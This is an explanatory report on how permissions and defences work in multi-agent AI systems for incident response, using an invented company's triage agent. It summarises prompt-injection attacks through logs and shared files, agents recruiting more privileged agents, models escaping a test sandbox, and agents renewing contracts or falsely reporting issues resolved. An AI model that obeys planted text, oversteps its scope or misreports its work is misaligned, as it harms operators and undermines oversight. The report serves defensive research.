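According to Kolhe, the security company AppOmni disclosed in 2025 that agents with few privileges in Now Assist, a commercial ServiceNow product, could find more powerful agents, enlist them and extract data. This second-hand account describes a deliberate exploit, so it is evidence that such recruitment is possible, but not that agents often do it by accident.

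Surapani and colleagues are also concerned about *shadow agents*, which can call tools even though the organisation hasn't registered them or put anyone in charge of them. An example would be an analyst's private script that uses a copied access key. They point out that a burdensome approval process encourages people to build shadow agents, so registering an agent should be easier than avoiding registration.

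An agent can also gain privileges after it has been approved. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector, the software linking an agent to a service, may gain a write action in an update. For example, an update could add a delete function to the evidence sub-agent's log search without changing the sub-agent itself. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them.

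The six agencies want developers to keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and deny access to any that aren't on it. They would also forbid agents from starting unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of the grants. A registry would stop the analyst's script but not the email search, because the legal department's agent is registered.

The company needs a list of permitted handoffs, and software in front of each agent that refuses tasks from agents not permitted to send them. With 20 agents there are 380 possible one-way handoffs, so listing the few that are allowed is easier than listing those that aren't. However, an unusual incident may call for a specialist nobody thought to include. The evidence sub-agent should then tell the triage agent what it needs, and the triage agent can ask a person.

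### Emergency access that outlives the incident

Suppose the report at 14:20 points to a stolen administrator password. The triage agent can't disable administrator accounts, so the security manager gives the account sub-agent that power until midnight. The team closes the case at 16:00. For the next eight hours, the sub-agent can lock out any administrator even though no open case requires it. If the manager forgets to set an expiry time, the power might last for months, and a false alert could then lock out the people needed to correct it.

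Surapani and colleagues call this *authorization decay*, where permission that was right at one point becomes excessive as the situation changes. A token's expiry time prevents only part of the problem, because it can come long after the work has finished, as here, or halfway through an urgent job. Surapani and colleagues would also consider whether the task is complete, when someone last approved it and how often the agent has used the permission, since a call that makes sense as the first step may be wrong as the fiftieth.

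A token can remain valid after the case is closed, and OpenAI points out that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Services may also cache old access decisions. In a scenario from the six agencies, a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, and an attacker who compromises one of its components uses those permissions to reach sensitive account functions.

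This risk is worth taking seriously because tokens and stored decisions are known to work this way. But the agencies' scenario is invented, and neither OpenAI's guide nor the review by Surapani and colleagues describes a real organisation harmed by an agent's leftover emergency access.

This kind of widening is fairly easy to find. If every temporary permission carries a case number, the company can search each day for live permissions that belong to closed cases. It can also remove permissions automatically when a case closes, then confirm with the identity system that they are gone. If permissions expire very quickly, however, people who must constantly approve renewals tend to choose "remember my approval", which makes the access permanent again.

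### Instructions that an agent reads too broadly

Suppose the security manager writes "contain the threat" instead of "isolate W-17 for 30 minutes". The triage agent finds that 39 other workstations have contacted the same server, which also hosts a popular web page. It isolates all 40 machines and disables their users' accounts. Each action is within the agent's scope and arguably contains the threat.

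OpenAI illustrates the problem with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask first, and conventional software would stop because it had no rule for the situation.

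A vague instruction can lead an agent to use its existing permissions for a purpose nobody approved, but it doesn't grant new ones. Vague wording therefore does the most damage when something else has already given the agent more authority than its task needs. If the triage agent's token covered only W-17, the agent could misread "contain the threat" without affecting the other 39 workstations.

Two real incidents resemble this. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

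A more serious case came from a test of cyber skills at OpenAI. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's solution. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal use. It shows how far a capable model may go to complete a task without those safeguards.

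None of these agents was responding to an attack on its own company, but a triage agent also has a goal and several ways of reaching it. The warning sign in its logs would be a response out of proportion to the alert, such as 40 isolations after an alert about one workstation.

The company can reduce the risk by having the word "contain" trigger its fixed template for isolating one workstation. The six agencies also recommend explicit rules about what an agent must not do. Such rules are more reliable in software that can refuse an action than in a prompt. OpenAI advises pausing to request a new decision if the job goes beyond the original task. That delay could be harmful if all 40 workstations really were infected, so the company should decide in advance what evidence would justify a wider response.

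### The six agencies' advice on privilege

On 1 May, the US civilian cyber agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The agencies' main scenario on privilege combines several of the causes above. An organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies likewise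 warn that an attacker who takes over one agent can harm any others that trust it completely.

To prevent this, the agencies suggest separating the roles of orchestrator, reader and actuator. At the invented company, these would be the triage agent, the evidence sub-agent and the isolation sub-agent. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. For high-impact actions, an agent should receive a credential only when it needs one, and a central service should check identity and permission at every request. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs. By the same reasoning, a quarantine agent shouldn't be able to hide machines from the security console, but CrowdStrike's write permission for hosts allows it to.

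The document makes dozens of recommendations but doesn't rank them or give data on how much each one reduces the risk. This gives a company with limited staff little help in deciding where to begin.

Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out a triage agent that can isolate a database server. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate was more positive about security work and wrote that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. It still recommended starting with well-defined, lower-risk uses and adding privileges as confidence grows. Isolating one ordinary workstation for half an hour could reasonably count as such a use if the agent's permission covers only that workstation.

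## How permitted actions combine into a forbidden result

A scope determines only whether a particular agent may take a particular action on a particular machine. Agents working on the same case can all pass this check at every step and still jointly produce a result the company would never have allowed.

### A password leak and a login outage

Suppose the invented company adds a reporting agent, which is allowed to send files from the case folder to an outside supplier that analyses malicious software. The evidence sub-agent saves a *memory image* of W-17 in the folder. The image is a copy of everything in the machine's working memory, which can include passwords. The reporting agent then sends the folder to the supplier. The evidence sub-agent is allowed to read memory and the reporting agent is allowed to send files, but together they have given an outsider the image and any company passwords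 it contained.

Narrowing scopes at each handoff doesn't prevent permitted actions from combining into a forbidden result, because no agent has to exceed its scope. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on a method for containing faulty agents, points out that data can cross between branches of a delegation chain through a shared workspace, even when every agent gets its permissions from a single parent.

Two servers, L-1 and L-2, handle the company's logins, and either can do the work alone. Both show odd traffic, so the triage agent assigns each to a separate isolation sub-agent. Each sub-agent sees that the other server is running and isolates the one it was assigned. Now nobody can log in, perhaps not even the analysts who would have to release the servers.

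AI agents make mistakes of this general kind even without an attacker. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on a calendar task in which it could share any single detail but had consent to share only a limited total. The model exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. Software that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced the failures to 20 in 60. Software that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second model never exceeded the limit, so the risk also depends on the model.

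People who approve actions one by one have similar trouble. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests. In one scenario, the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send it to an approved auditor, although the user had allowed only totals. Volunteers who saw just a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts organised around the actions' combined consequence approved 24.2%. The difference between the log and the organised version could be due to chance. Both took about twice as long to read as the short description.

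### Composition closure

Muruaga's remedy, *composition closure*, is to check each action against what the agents have already done in the same session. The company writes a list X of pairs of action types that must not both occur. Software outside the models keeps a set H of the types used so far. It refuses a new action of type *t* if

{t, u} ∈ X for some type u in H

The company's scopes already forbid "read" together with "send outside", but the rule had no effect while no agent could send anything out. It now stops the password leak, because copying the memory image puts "read" in H and the software then refuses the reporting agent's request. The two agents must share one history for this to work, since with separate histories one would contain only "read" and the other only "send outside".

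Some attacks contain no forbidden pair of actions. In Muruaga's example, an agent reads a confidential document, writes a new file and sends it to someone inside the organisation. Reading something and then sending it to a colleague is ordinary office work, so banning that pair would be impractical. Muruaga therefore also forbids certain ordered sequences, such as reading, writing and then sending internally. The software blocks any action that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if the agents did other things in between.

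Order matters for the company's rule too. Under the pair rule, if the reporting agent sends a malware sample at 14:10, the software must refuse every later read in that session, which would end the investigation. Forbidding only the sequence "read, then send outside" would allow those later reads.

Muruaga proves that composition closure prevents a forbidden outcome if that outcome requires a particular pair of action types and the pair is on the list. Applied to the passwords, the proof works by contradiction:

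1. Suppose the agents leaked the passwords, which requires both a read and a send.
2. The software admitted one of these actions after the other.
3. When it checked the later action, the earlier action's type was already in H.
4. The pair is on the list, so the software would have refused the later action. The leak therefore can't have happened.

For a forbidden sequence, the same argument applies to its last action.

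The proof holds only if the list includes at least one necessary pair for every outcome the company wants to prevent, and the software admits actions one at a time. If two agents submit a read and a send at the same moment, and the software checks both before recording either, both pass. Only the checks have to run one at a time, and on an idle laptop-class processor, Muruaga's software completed 99% of its full checks within 0.24 milliseconds.

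The list must also stay fixed during a session, but the task's intent specification can override the ban on a pair beforehand by explicitly authorising both action types. A task such as "Collect evidence from W-17 and send it to the supplier" could therefore switch off the rule that protects the passwords. Forbidden sequences allow no such override, so a ban on reading before sending would stop the supplier from receiving anything.

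The action type "read" covers both reading a harmless log and reading a memory image full of passwords. The company could define "read memory image" as a separate type and forbid sending only after an action of that type. This rule would still block sending a harmless malware sample if anyone had copied a memory image earlier in the session.

Tracking the files themselves is more precise. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file, and the new file inherits the history of all of them. The reporting agent could then send the malware sample but not the memory image or anything made from it. The monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations in their tests. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. However, the reporting agent could not send even a short report based on the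 memory image, whether or not the report contained passwords. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes a related approach, with rules about the chain of events that led to an action, which may include several agents and tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is much coarser. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these three properties in a session:

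- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with outsiders.

The triage agent has all three properties, since it reads text that attackers may have written, has access to the company's logs and can isolate machines. Splitting the properties among sub-agents would technically satisfy the rule, but the password leak shows that agents with separate permissions can still combine them through files.

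Some leaks aren't visible in any single session. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers one time slot if the user has an ordinary meeting and a different one if the user has a confidential interview. Neither offer is suspicious alone, but someone who knows the pattern can infer the interview. Pandey and colleagues prove that software which examines one session at a time can't catch this without also raising false alarms on harmless sessions. When nine language models reviewed such sessions step by step, eight flagged nothing in 30 tests each. When shown two sessions side by side, eight of the nine detected the leak every time.

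### Tests of composition closure

Muruaga tested the method without a live model, using two collections of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench. The tests assumed that the agent had already obeyed the attacker, and measured whether the software would block the resulting action. Every attack therefore counted as a success when there was no defence.

| Attacks | Success with a complete list | Success with an incomplete list |
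|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544) | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510) | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy (200) | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive (200) | 0% | 100% |

The zeros mostly confirm the proof, since a complete list should block these combinations. The list for InjecAgent lacked just one pair, and that gap let through two in five thefts. A security team that forgets one combination could therefore lose much of the protection without noticing.

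Direct harm is difficult to stop because a single permitted action, such as an order to isolate the wrong workstation, may cause it without any forbidden combination. The stealthy attacks that succeeded used two kinds of data-export tool that the test setup had labelled "write" instead of "send outside". The existing rule would have blocked them if the tools had been labelled correctly.

Muruaga also ran live models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks, none of which is incident response. To simulate a compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The experiment covered 609 pairings of a task with an attack.

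| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Composition closure was the main defence against sending things out. The improvements against destruction and manipulation came from the intent specification, which limits an agent to actions relevant to its task. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker used a type of action that the task needed, such as adding a calendar entry. The other four deleted a file, because the list lacked the pair "read" and "delete". An attacker who steered the isolation sub-agent to the wrong machine would also be using a type of action that its task needs, so the specification would have to name the machine as well as the type of action.

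These results are good, but the simulated attacker was fairly simple. It acted at one fixed point and didn't adapt when the software refused something. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the defence, and the software blocked 23. The one that succeeded split a read and a send between two sessions, each with its own history. Progent, a system that uses rules for individual tools, also stopped every attack in a comparison on AgentDojo and completed tasks at a similar rate. The evidence is therefore stronger for enforcing rules outside the model than for composition closure in particular.

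The defence also made the agents less useful. Across 949 pairings, their task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. With simulated approval, the rate still fell by 10 points on banking tasks but did not fall on travel tasks. An unfinished task could do more harm in cyber defence than in travel booking, because an incomplete quarantine could leave an intruder connected, so the company would need to measure the drop on its own incidents.

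### Two actions of the same type

Each pair in Muruaga's list has two different action types, so the list can't catch the login outage, in which both actions are "isolate". An ordered sequence could include the same type twice, but forbidding "isolate, isolate" would also stop the agents from isolating W-23 after W-17.

The company could define "isolate a login server" as its own type of action and forbid it from occurring twice. This would prevent the outage in the example, but the rule relies on the history of actions, which doesn't show which servers are running. If L-1 is back in service by 14:40, the software will still refuse to isolate L-2. If L-1 is down for maintenance, the history contains no isolation, so the software will let an agent disconnect the only working login server.

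A numerical limit has the same weakness. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent with a limit of two transfers attempted three, and the software blocked the third. A blast-radius budget could work similarly. If each login server had a rating of 0.16, isolating both would use 0.32 and exceed the company's ceiling of 0.30. Isolating one login server and eight workstations would also exceed the ceiling, though it might be the right response.

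A better rule for this case is "at least one login server must stay connected", checked against the servers' current state. The check and the isolation have to happen as one step. Otherwise each sub-agent can find the other server running and isolate its own, as they did in the example.

Even a single agent can act on old information. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested this in a simulated telephone company by changing a fact after the agent had read it. With ordinary policy checks at each action, the agent relied on the old fact in all 10 runs. It never did so when software recorded what the agent had read and checked whether it was still current.

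A rule about the state of the network also requires an accurate description of what each action does. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defensive agents on a practice network. Blocking a machine also stopped its security software from sending alerts, so the defending agent could no longer see what happened on that machine.

### Several sub-agents with one budget

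Muruaga's proof about blast radius compares a child agent with its parent along a single chain. Suppose the triage agent has 0.24 of its budget left and gives each of three sub-agents a limit of 0.24. Each sub-agent stays within its parent's limit, so the proof holds for each one, but together they can use 0.72. If isolating a workstation uses 0.02, they can isolate 36 workstations instead of 12.

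Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it together, even if each call is within the limit, when they check the budget before acting and record their spending afterwards. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with three sub-agents and a shared budget of 60 units for the cost of using a model. Each call cost 23 units. In all 30 runs, all three sub-agents saw the full budget and made their calls, spending 69 units in total. When the software locked the budget and reserved an estimated 31 units before each call, only one sub-agent could proceed and no run overspent. The model settings made the runs nearly identical, so the test shows that the fault can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. Khan also found the same pattern in 11 entries in a catalogue of budget problems from public software projects.

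Showing agents the running total doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Heng gave teams of three agents a joint limit of 20 commands on a programming task and ran each version five times. Ordinary teams used 57 to 72 commands. Teams that could see the current count used far fewer but still exceeded the limit in four of the five runs. When software refused the twenty-first command, no team exceeded the limit, and the teams made about as much progress on the task as before. The differences are large, though five runs per version is a small sample.

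The company therefore needs one shared ledger that reserves part of the budget before each action. Wei and Xiong prove that this keeps the total within the budget B, however many sub-agents there are. The ledger maintains

reserved + spent ≤ B

The ledger accepts a reservation only if the sum of the "reserved" and "spent" amounts will stay within the limit. Carrying out the action moves its amount from "reserved" to "spent", which leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose 0.24 remains and the three sub-agents each ask to isolate five workstations. Each workstation uses 0.02, so each request uses 0.10. The ledger accepts two requests, which leaves 0.04, enough for the third sub-agent to isolate only two workstations.

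Alternatively, the triage agent could divide the budget in advance and give each sub-agent 0.08, enough for four workstations. This also protects the total, and the sub-agents can keep working if they lose contact with the ledger. But a sub-agent that finds five infected workstations has to stop at four, even if the others haven't used their shares. Shares can also be too small to use. When Khan split the 60 units three ways, each share of 20 was less than the estimated amount needed for a call, so no sub-agent could do anything.

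Lost replies can also let agents exceed the budget. Suppose the budget allows one more isolation. A sub-agent reserves that amount and orders the isolation of W-23, but the endpoint service doesn't reply. If the ledger releases the reservation after a minute, another sub-agent can use that amount to isolate W-31. The order for W-23 may then go through late, leaving one machine too many isolated. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes keeping the amount reserved until the service proves whether the action took place. If no proof arrives, that part of the budget is permanently lost. This is safe, but an unreliable endpoint service could use up the budget without isolating anything.

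The ledger must also count every action the limit is meant to cover. Heng's first attempt to enforce the command limit made no difference because the software counted entries in an internal record instead of the commands themselves. Similarly, if a company counts isolations but not firewall blocks, its agents could keep cutting off machines through the firewall without using any of the budget.

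## What happens when attackers plant instructions in the evidence

A shared ledger can limit how many machines the agents isolate, but it has no effect on which ones they choose. An attacker can influence that choice by planting text in the evidence the agents read. Planted text can also convince them that nothing is wrong.

### Why security agents are unusually exposed

Intruders can count on a triage agent reading the instructions they plant, because the company's own systems record the intrusion and pass the record to the agent. Intruders choose much of what goes into that record, such as the web address they request or the username they try at a login page, and a good logging system copies it word for word. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore recommends that designers assume attackers can write some of the text in their logs. Decoys, which are fake resources set up to attract intruders,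 increase this risk if intruders can write to them.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out that a single request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it. Blocking the request doesn't necessarily help. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports an August 2026 demonstration by the security startup Tenet. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request but logged its full text. When an analyst asked the coding agent Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed the planted instructions, pointed the company's web domain at the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. The attack worked nine times out of ten. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it has an interest in alarming results.

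There is also some evidence of real attempts. Slides from a 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference report injection attacks aimed explicitly at AI-based security analysis, although the speakers still left open whether the threat was realistic.

### Planted text in the W-17 case

Suppose the address that W-17 contacted at 14:02 contains a sentence posing as a note from the company's security team, which calls the contact harmless. The triage agent believes it:

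| Stage | What the planted claim looks like | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Part of a web address on a known malicious server | The attacker |
| Triage summary | A finding that the contact was harmless | The triage agent |
| Task for the evidence sub-agent | A reason to collect only basic records | The triage agent |
| Case file | A conclusion supported by two agents | The company's own agents |

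The triage agent restates the claim in its summary and leaves out the source, so the claim no longer looks like outside material. The evidence sub-agent then receives an ordinary task from the agent it is supposed to obey, without any label that marked the log entry as untrusted. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure *instruction boundary collapse*, meaning that the system no longer separates instructions from content.

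Tenet showed in a commercial product that an attacker's instructions can appear to come from a trusted agent. Seer, an AI agent in the error-tracking service Sentry, read a planted report and adopted the report's fake fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code.

In the W-17 case, the triage agent closes the alert and the intruder's program keeps running. Planted text can also lead the agents to isolate a healthy machine. If it names the login server L-1 as the source of the infection, the triage agent may order L-1's isolation. The order succeeds because the isolation sub-agent's role covers all 1,260 machines, and the attacker has disrupted a server they never entered. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (2025) adds that attackers can plant text about invented events to distract defenders while the real attack happens elsewhere.

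### Measured success rates

Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, artificial logs containing real types of attack, and added planted text to each malicious entry. The model labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. An attack succeeded if the model called the entry harmless, left out or played down the danger, or advised doing nothing. Each figure below is the success rate of the most effective of four kinds of planted text, over 120 malicious entries:

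| Task | No defence | Outside text marked | Marked, suspicious phrases removed | Marked, output limited to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang also report that the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. That average includes two kinds of planted text that almost never worked, including blunt orders to ignore previous instructions, but a real attacker would choose a kind that works. False claims of authority worked best for labelling, and text that imitated the log's structure worked best for summaries.

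The summary result is the most worrying for a triage agent, because the agent's summary shapes every later task. The model omitted the attack or described it more mildly, and rarely wrote that the entry was harmless, so a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. However, the test covered only one old, small model without tools.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested agents that could act. Eight models investigated faults in cloud systems, using logs and other records that contained planted commands. Shah's software intercepted every command before it could run. Each model faced 32 planted commands five times, and also read ten harmless records five times each. These are the results for five of the models:

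| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried one after reading harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried the exact planted command and detected the injection in 115 of 160 trials. It still tried other dangerous commands in 31 trials, but never when the records were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless records as with planted instructions, which suggests a more general tendency to act too freely. In one case, Gemini identified a command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and tried to run the rest.

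Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything reduced the share of planted commands they attempted to under 2% for every model except Llama, which still attempted 30%. That is encouraging for the evidence sub-agent, which only has to investigate, but the isolation sub-agent has to act, so it can't be given the same instruction.

The closest evidence on attacks that trick agents into harming healthy systems comes from agents that manage networks. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested three models on operational records containing planted text. Without defences, the models took unsafe actions in 82.5% of 240 runs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which misleading telemetry led operations agents to compromise the systems they were managing. Neither result gives a rate for wrongful quarantines by a triage agent.

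Attack success rates depend heavily on how they are scored. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scoring checked what the agent did with the tool. Shah's figures for planted commands avoid this problem because they include only exact matches.

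### Three demonstrations with several agents

Kolhe summarises three demonstrations from 2025 that show how a misled agent can use another agent's authority. None involved a security operations centre.

In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red in September, Rehberger describes his attack on coding assistants that share a folder. GitHub Copilot rewrote Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code then ran the attacker's code. This gave the attacker whatever access Claude Code had on that machine. The mistaken assumption was that only the user, or software the user trusted, would write to the settings file. Willison (2025) noted that sensible agents could no longer change their own settings, but that when several ran together, one could change another's.

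Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which didn't consider the problem severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve the protections. In March 2026, *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the technique still worked. Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration and asking the user before an agent writes to hidden settings files. At the invented company, the evidence sub-agent shouldn't be able to edit the isolation sub-agent's instructions or list of tools.

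The financial assistant bought ten shares that its user hadn't requested because of an attack called *agent session smuggling*, which Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 demonstrated. The assistant had asked a malicious research agent for market news, and the research agent sent it extra requests that the user couldn't see before answering. In another test, such requests got the assistant to reveal the user's chat history and its own instructions. Contrary to one of Kolhe's two explanations, the buying tool had always belonged to the financial assistant, so the research agent used it through the assistant without having permission to trade.

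The financial assistant had trusted a collaborating agent to stick to the question. Unit 42 found no flaw in the A2A protocol itself and had not seen the attack in real use. It advises developers to end conversations that drift from the original task and to confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence. Signed identities help against impostors but not against a trusted agent that an attacker has taken over. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls every agent, as at the invented company. An attack would more likely come through an outside supplier's malware-analysis agent.

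Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested ServiceNow's Now Assist using an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's. He planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the test account's ticket. In other tests, the agents gave the test account the administrator role.

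The agents had the privileges of the administrator who started the task, even though a less privileged user had written the text they followed. That made them confused deputies. By default, the product put agents in the same team and let them find each other. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it wasn't a bug. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for such agents, recommends supervised execution for powerful tools and separate teams for separate jobs.

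These were controlled tests, but the weakness also exists in working systems. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports a way for one agent to attack another in the public code repository of Google's toolkit for building agents. The security company Pillar describes this as the first practical case found in a production environment.

### Four attack paths traced on paper

Mitra and colleagues traced four attacks through AgenticCyOps, their design for a centrally coordinated security operations centre:

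| Attack | Where the design intervenes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in an alert leads the monitoring agent to request more privileges from the identity system | Step 2: the agent's list of tools excludes the identity system | An attacker who controls the coordinator |
| A compromised analysis agent stores a false cause, which leads to the wrong repair | Step 1: a check compares the cause with the evidence | False rules in the policy store |
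| A forged tool reply tells the coordinator to delete a firewall rule | Step 2: a signature check finds the forgery, and several agents must agree to the deletion | A flaw in the protocol |
| The reporting agent leaks incident data and sends false warning signs to partner organisations | Step 1, only partly: limits on what the agent can read and send | Partners may accept the false data |

The design stops the first three attacks within two steps. It can't fully stop the fourth because Mitra and colleagues don't control partner organisations' checks.

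Mitra and colleagues did this analysis on paper, as they did their count of trust boundaries, and they acknowledge that a compromised checker could defeat the checks. The result also depends on the attacks they chose. In the first path, the planted instruction is to use a tool outside the monitoring agent's scope, which makes it easy to refuse. None of the four paths involves an agent that dismisses a real alert, although that was the failure Pandey and Bhujang measured most directly.

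### How well the defences work

Marking outside text as untrusted is cheap and often useful. In *NetInjectBench*, it reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% to 18.3%. The benefit depends on the model, though. *The Agent Knew* (2026) gave two models general office-style tasks and told them not to obey instructions in tool results. Attacks then succeeded 7.7% of the time against Gemma-4 and 26% of the time against gpt-oss. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an 18.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is

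1 − (1 − 0.183)¹⁰ ≈ 87%

Filters that look for planted instructions have mixed results. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same commands outside the logs. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from having a language model check each input. Detection rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But the test texts came from general collections of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules. Shah's commands imitated routine repair instructions, so they were harder to tell from real ones. The checks also increased the median response time from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is tolerable for a 30-minute quarantine.

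Structured messages keep agents from passing the attacker's wording to one another. Koutidis and colleagues let the model choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Ordinary software checks the details and writes the command. In a test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. One had the wrong kind of target, and the software would have rejected it. Four would have blocked an address when the expected response was to disable an account. All 41 were waiting for human approval and none ran, so the test provides little evidence about unattended use.

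Koutidis and colleagues credit the software check with preventing attacks on healthy systems, but it tests only whether a target has the right format, and L-1 has a valid address. The results for GPT-4o mini point to the same weakness, since planted text still changed a third of the model's labels when it could choose only from a fixed list. A task message should therefore record the source of each claim. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the log fields behind any harmless verdict. In the W-17 case, the citation would lead to a web address on the attacker's server.

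Independent confirmation is a more direct way to avoid isolating a healthy server. Before isolating L-1, software could require an alert about L-1 from a sensor whose records the attacker can't edit. A second model that reads the same log, or the first model's summary, isn't independent. *NetInjectBench* tested a rule of this kind, which allowed an action only if trusted records authorised it, and observed no unsafe actions. That result assumes the attacker can't tamper with those records. Requiring a sensor alert could also delay a justified quarantine of W-23 if evidence from W-17 pointed to it before any sensor did.

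A narrow scope limits what an agent can do even when every attempt to protect the model has failed. If the isolation sub-agent's token covers only W-17, planted text can't make it isolate L-1. But if the text misleads the triage agent, that agent may issue a valid token for L-1. The company should therefore have ordinary software copy the machine's identity from the alert, as in the fixed template for isolating a workstation.

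Limiting a triage agent's permissions doesn't prevent a false dismissal, because a fooled agent needs no special permission to do nothing. Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise inaction only when software can check the supporting evidence. For W-17, that could mean keeping the alert open until the endpoint records show which program contacted the server, regardless of the triage summary.

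## How permissions are checked and withdrawn during a response

Writing "isolate only W-17" in the isolation sub-agent's prompt makes the model less likely to name another machine, but doesn't prevent it. In Shah's tests, one model still attempted 30% of the planted commands after being told to investigate without fixing anything. Muruaga likewise says that "always ask before deleting" is only a request in a prompt, and becomes a limit when separate software refuses to delete anything without an approval.

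In an example from OpenAI, a coding agent has to fix a bug, but the code repository contains text telling it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own and recommends that the repository's rules block both changes. The agent may still waste time or propose a bad fix, but it can't put the fix into production.

In Muruaga's design, the enforcement point is a gateway between the agents and their tools, and a request it refuses never reaches the endpoint service. This works only if the agents have no other route to that service. If the isolation sub-agent had its own key to the service, it could bypass the gateway.

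### One request through the enforcement point

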